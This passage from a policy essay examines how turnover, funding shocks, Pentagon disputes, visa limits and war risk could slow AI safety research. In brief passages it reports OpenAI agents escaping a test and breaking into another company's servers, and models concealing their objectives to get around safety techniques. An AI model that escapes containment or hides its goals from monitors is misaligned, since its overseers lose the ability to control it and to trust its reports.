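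Turnover could still have made things worse in ways that are hard to see. A director with ten years' tenure and allies in Congress might have fought the order, or won an exception for findings about safeguards. Burns lasted four days, and Fall came from a job advising the deputy Commerce Secretary. Executives at agencies with long vacancies report worse performance and less planning. The centre promised guidance on the security of AI agents in March, but had no permanent head to see it through after July. The Associated Press mentions staff departures but gives no number. If the best testers left, the damage would be in confidential work that outsiders never see.

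The centre still had exceptional people in July, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research on language models at OpenAI. Losing him would do more harm than the percentage of staff lost would suggest, as losing a few leading physicists did in Germany.

Comparing the two institutes can't establish how much politics mattered, because the countries differ in many ways besides the amount of turmoil at their testing bodies. Most leading developers are American, so an American report that embarrasses one of them hurts a national industry, while British reports mostly concern foreign companies. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, which gives the institute a route into government that the American centre lacked until this autumn. A difference-in-differences analysis would have to assume parallel trends, which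 nobody can justify well with one body on each side and only three years of records.

Evidence from more institutes would help. Both institutes belong to an international network of government AI testers, and a researcher could count what each member published before and after a change of government, a budget cut or a new director. The count should include results shared privately with developers, because otherwise a change in secrecy would look like a change in output.

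### The bills before Congress

The centre's duties aren't written into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act would have changed that and raised the centre's budget to $20 million a year, the most that House rules allowed. It also called for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. An earlier and broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorized $100 million. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

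Writing the centre into law would make it harder to close, but wouldn't by itself stop a president from replacing its head or ordering its staff not to publish. To prevent such an order, Congress would have to require the centre to release its results, with a narrow exception for dangerous details.

By December, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law, as Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

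- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, has gone through several versions. The revised one would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable if their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

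The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and gave the government power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to Policy Gradients. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have run the system, and the Commerce Secretary could have appointed that person without a Senate vote. The forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Senate must confirm all the department's other under secretaries, and that the text did not mention the existing centre. Skipping confirmation would fill the post sooner, which helps when agencies wait so long for confirmed leaders, but a secretary who can appoint a regulator alone can probably replace one just as easily.

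All three proposals would also need many more testers than the centre has. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about an earlier blueprint, whose testing requirement would bind companies only as far as the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. If five developers each released six models a year, and a thorough test took ten people a month, the 30 tests would take 300 person-months, or 25 people working full-time. With only ten testers, the government would have to hold most models back for months or approve them without full testing, and companies would press hard for approval.

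Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it early in 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028. Until then, the government would depend on the same voluntary agreements and small centre.

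## How exposed alignment research is

Governments test AI systems, but companies, universities and donor-funded groups do most of the research into making them safe. Many of these researchers are in a very different position from German professors in 1933 or American biologists waiting for a federal grant. Their field is young and growing fast, many of them have private funding, and a lot of their work needs only computers and access to AI models.

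### Who does the work and who pays

In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment, and another 500 on AI policy and related subjects, according to a public list based on websites and staff profiles. The technical researchers were spread across 67 organizations, an average of nine people each, and their number had been growing by about 21% a year. These figures are rough. A newer version of the list raised the estimates for past years, and one reader calculated that the number of technical researchers in 2025 could be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people.

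The field looks wider when measured by papers. A tracker of selected conferences lists 954 AI safety papers for 2026 and 9 for 2019. Only 150 of the 954 had backing from a dedicated safety organization or funder. Many of the other papers' authors probably work at universities, where the studies of purges and grant gaps apply directly. But the tracker misses reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work, so it probably overstates the universities' share.

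Charitable money for alignment research comes mostly from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. It helped fund 120 of the papers in the tracker, while the next two charitable funders supported 10 and 8. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research. Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), though most of that is for computing power rather than safety.

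The largest employers of alignment researchers have their headquarters in two cities. Anthropic and OpenAI are in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is in London, as is the British government's AI Security Institute. A crisis that emptied either city would displace many of the field's leading researchers at once.

Growth offers some protection. At 21% a year, the field would replace a 10% loss of staff in about seven months, though with less experienced people, whereas the German departments that lost their leading scientists had not recovered by 1980. But the number of people making AI more powerful is growing faster, at perhaps 30% to 40% a year by one reader's estimate, based partly on OpenAI's total staff. If capabilities research grew by 35% a year and safety by 21%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would halve in about six years, even without a crisis.

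### The collapse of a donor

The FTX Future Fund was the charity that depended on Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. It gave $132 million in 262 grants, an average of about $500,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*, which summarizes a PYMNTS news report. The grants covered many subjects besides AI. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, some researchers lost money the fund had promised them, and some had to leave their PhD programmes.

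Other funders responded within days. A small group called Nonlinear offered emergency grants, and Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected people working on AI risk, biosecurity and related causes. According to *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, Open Philanthropy did not guarantee funding and judged applications by its usual standard. It had also warned that if FTX's money disappeared, it would have to reject a larger share of projects, because more good ones would be competing for the same budget.

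Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to this kind of work and ended the pause by 30 January 2023, less than three months after the collapse. Funding gaps of one to three months pushed graduate students and postdocs out of NIH-funded laboratories, so even a quick recovery by the funders may have been too slow for some of the people they paid.

Open Philanthropy eventually spent $753,162 on career transitions for people who had lost Future Fund grants, enough to support 15 people for a year at $50,000 each. This total excludes grants to organizations, so it doesn't measure how much of the lost money was replaced.

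The public list of safety organizations shows the field growing through this period, but it can't show whether the collapse did harm. For simplicity, it lists each organization at its present size for every year since its founding, so a group that lost half its staff in 2023 and later rehired them would appear never to have shrunk.

### OpenAI's dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said it had investigated them and found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't identify the information.

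The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

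Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can reasonably dismiss people who leak secrets, and the researchers have an interest in denying that they did. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that their letter to OpenAI's safety committees also expressed concern that the company's messages about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The only evidence of this so far is the researchers' own concern. If they are right, the harm is much larger than the loss of three people, because METR and other outside testers rely on staff who will answer their questions frankly.

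Like the FTX collapse, these dismissals did not require any political instability.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was political from the start. The company signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the military from using Claude for autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

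President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered its products removed within 180 days. But the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos Preview model in April (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and blocked Trump's ban. But in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority shared Hegseth's worry that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic argues that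 AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Anthropic says the March designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company's revenue per employee rose by about 371% in a year, so it could probably still afford its safety research. The designation may do more harm by making other companies less willing to set limits. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic told the court the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment if they refuse Pentagon demands. A smaller developer with one large government customer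 would find it much harder to refuse.

A second government intervention was at least partly about safety. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that in June 2026 Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the export controls that blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) explains that Anthropic suspended access to both models for every customer and restored it once the government lifted the restrictions. Any university or nonprofit team studying those models as an ordinary customer would have lost access too.

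At the time, David Sacks, a main author of the government's AI policy, had stepped back from daily work, and another, Sriram Krishnan, was about to leave. A government can therefore act quickly on a suspected danger while its experts are leaving, though it may not act well.

### Four kinds of crisis

Nobody has measured how much different crises would slow AI safety and capabilities research, so the last column of the table is a judgment based on what each kind of work needs.

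| Crisis | What AI research would lose first | Which work would probably slow more |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | private capital | capabilities, unless companies cut their safety teams first |
| War over Taiwan | new chips | capabilities, unless the military takes the remaining chips |
| Visa limits | foreign staff | safety work at small groups |
| US political crisis | legal protection and some public grants | safety, if the government punishes caution |

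**Recession.** Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports a lower figure, $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, probably because leases are only part of the total. If the $800 billion fell due evenly over eight years, the cash would cover about 16 months of payments without new revenue or investment. Anthropic is not close to running out of cash, since its operations brought in more than they used in the first half of 2026, but its growth depends on customers and investors who might pull back in a recession.

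Safety research is much cheaper, so a company could protect it in a recession, but it might not want to. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and a company that believes this has a strong reason to cut other work before that automation. Donor-funded groups are a limited backup because some of their largest donors hold their wealth in technology shares. A market crash could reduce company and donor funding in the same month.

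Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. According to Zhou, Anthropic told investors that a conflict or blockade there could severely disrupt the supply for years. Chips already installed would keep working, so researchers could go on testing existing models. Capabilities research would slow more because it has relied on rapid growth in computing power. In the race model, that would give safety research more time.

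This advantage could reverse if governments at war took over the remaining computing power for military projects, leaving safety teams with little. Chinese developers might also narrow the gap, because American export controls already limit their access to the best chips and they might therefore lose less than American companies. But a war would hurt China in other ways, and it is hard to predict which country's AI research would suffer more.

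In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for certain H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreigners. A judge in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026, contradicting an earlier ruling, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that courts were still blocking its collection in October. The government has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265. A large AI company could pay either fee, but for a nine-person nonprofit hiring a researcher at a salary of $150,000, a $100,000 fee would raise the first-year cost by two-thirds.

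Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that immigration limits could make it harder to recruit, and that its public advocacy on AI policy could expose its staff to visa measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't identify any visa action that has happened. Export controls could do similar damage by cutting off foreign researchers' access to a model even if they keep their visas. According to Zhou, people of certain nationalities may need government permission to see controlled technology or source code even inside the United States.

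Safety researchers refused entry to the United States could often work in London instead, so visa limits would move more alignment research than they stopped. Access to unreleased models, which AI companies keep to themselves, would be harder to replace.

If a US political crisis brought a repeat of the 2025 grant cuts, it would mainly harm the university researchers who write many alignment papers, because alignment depends much less on public grants than medicine does. Companies have more to fear from hostile officials than from grant cuts. The Pentagon punished one company for restricting its product, and a company that removed every restriction would have avoided that punishment. Anthropic also lists nationalization among its risks (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*), and a government that seized an AI company in an emergency would probably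 want its most powerful models first. This is the strongest reason to think political trouble would slow safety more than capabilities, but it relies heavily on one dispute, in which the courts have partly protected the company.

### When AI does the research

If AI systems do more of the research, losing scientists should matter less and losing chips more. Suppose a safety team produces 10 units of work, 9 from people and 1 from AI. Losing half its staff leaves 5.5 units, and losing half its chips leaves 9.5. If people instead produce 2 units and AI produces 8, losing half the staff leaves 9 units and losing half the chips leaves 6.

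Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", Nolan reports. This is evidence that the shift has begun at one leading company, but it gives no percentage. In a prospectus, companies have reasons to exaggerate what their models can do and to list every conceivable risk so that investors can't sue later.

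The calculation holds only if the remaining staff can supervise all the AI's work. If a person must check each result, losing half the checkers halves the useful output, however many chips are left. Safety work may need more checking than other research. Anthropic also warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. A misaligned model that does safety research could undermine the work meant to catch it. Capabilities research is easier to check, since researchers can often see whether the new model scores higher.

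Relying on AI could also weaken the skills of the people who remain. If a government or a chip shortage took the models away, a safety team whose models had written its tests for years might be in the same position as the workers who tried to make Fogbank again.

### Forecasts of a delay

Some researchers have estimated how likely outside events are to delay advanced AI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied the chances of ten steps they thought necessary for AI to do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost. The first five were technical and economic, such as inventing the algorithms and making enough chips, and had a combined chance of about 1%. The other five were avoiding events that could delay AI.

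| Event | Chance that it delays such AI beyond 2043 |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 30% |
| War, for example over Taiwan | 30% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 10% |
| Pandemic | 10% |
| Severe depression | 5% |

Together, these gave a 62% chance of at least one delay, which reduced the overall probability to 0.4%. AI has advanced so quickly since 2023 that their probabilities for the algorithm and cost steps now look far too low. The estimates for war and depression don't depend on those steps, so they could still be reasonable, but they are the judgments of two people.

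If dangerous AI is five years away instead of twenty, a war or depression is much less likely to interrupt the AI race. For example, a 30% chance over 20 years of a war that delays AI development means about 1.8% a year if the risk is constant, or about 9% over five years. This weakens the argument that alignment depends on long-term stability, provided that AI itself doesn't make war more likely.

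Clare's later estimates of great-power war are similar but don't cover how much a war would slow AI. Anthropic's 2026 filing is more specific about how a delay could happen but gives no probabilities. In it, Anthropic warned of a conflict over Taiwan and said that export restrictions like those of June could return, last longer or cover more models. A deliberate slowdown could also cause a delay. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators, but that any slowing has to happen across the industry.

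### AI as a cause of instability

Rapid progress in AI could make war more likely, so the assumption that the yearly risk of war stays constant may be wrong. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things both sides could have kept. One of his answers was that they may be unable to trust each other's promises about the future.

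Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by going to war. Today each has an even chance of winning everything, so each expects 40 points from fighting (50 − 10) and would prefer any peaceful deal that gives it more. Now suppose that one country, the leader, will have AI weapons next year that give it a 90% chance of winning. It could then expect 80 points from war and would have no reason to accept less in a deal, so its rival would get 20 at most. The rival does better by fighting today, when it can expect 40. The leader could promise it 45 points permanently, which would leave both better off than fighting today, but nothing would make the leader keep that promise once it had the weapons.

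Fearon's second explanation was that states hide their strength. AI could add to this problem if a country made military advances that its rivals knew nothing about, or wrongly believed that a rival was about to pull ahead. Leaders would also have little time to understand new weapons before deciding how to respond, and could start a war by mistake.

AI might also help keep the peace. Better tools could help governments verify agreements, understand what their rivals want, and find deals that benefit both sides. But leaders would have to trust these tools before relying on them in a crisis, and the dangerous changes could come before that trust develops.

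Uncertainty about whether AI makes war more or less likely raises the expected risk. Take the 1.8% yearly chance of a war that would delay AI, and suppose AI is equally likely to divide or multiply it by ten. The chance of war over five years would then be about 1% or 63%. The average is 32%, more than three times the 9% at the constant rate, because the risk has little room to fall and a lot of room to rise. The factor of ten is invented, but the same asymmetry holds for smaller changes.

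Within countries, AI could weaken governments through cyberattacks, surveillance and the concentration of wealth. Anthropic says that in September 2025 a hacking group backed by the Chinese state used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 targets around the world, including government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. The attribution to China is Anthropic's own, and Zhou treats it as a one-sided claim. Anthropic has also warned investors that AI could concentrate power in ways that "destabilize the geopolitical order", according to Nolan.

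AI has already caused friction inside the American government. Axios reported that the June dispute over Anthropic's models deepened a clash between Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was too slow. The quarrel was far less serious than a coup or a civil war, but the officials involved were deciding how to respond to dangerous models. If each new generation of AI sets off a similar dispute, political stability could decline fastest just as alignment researchers need governments to act on their results.
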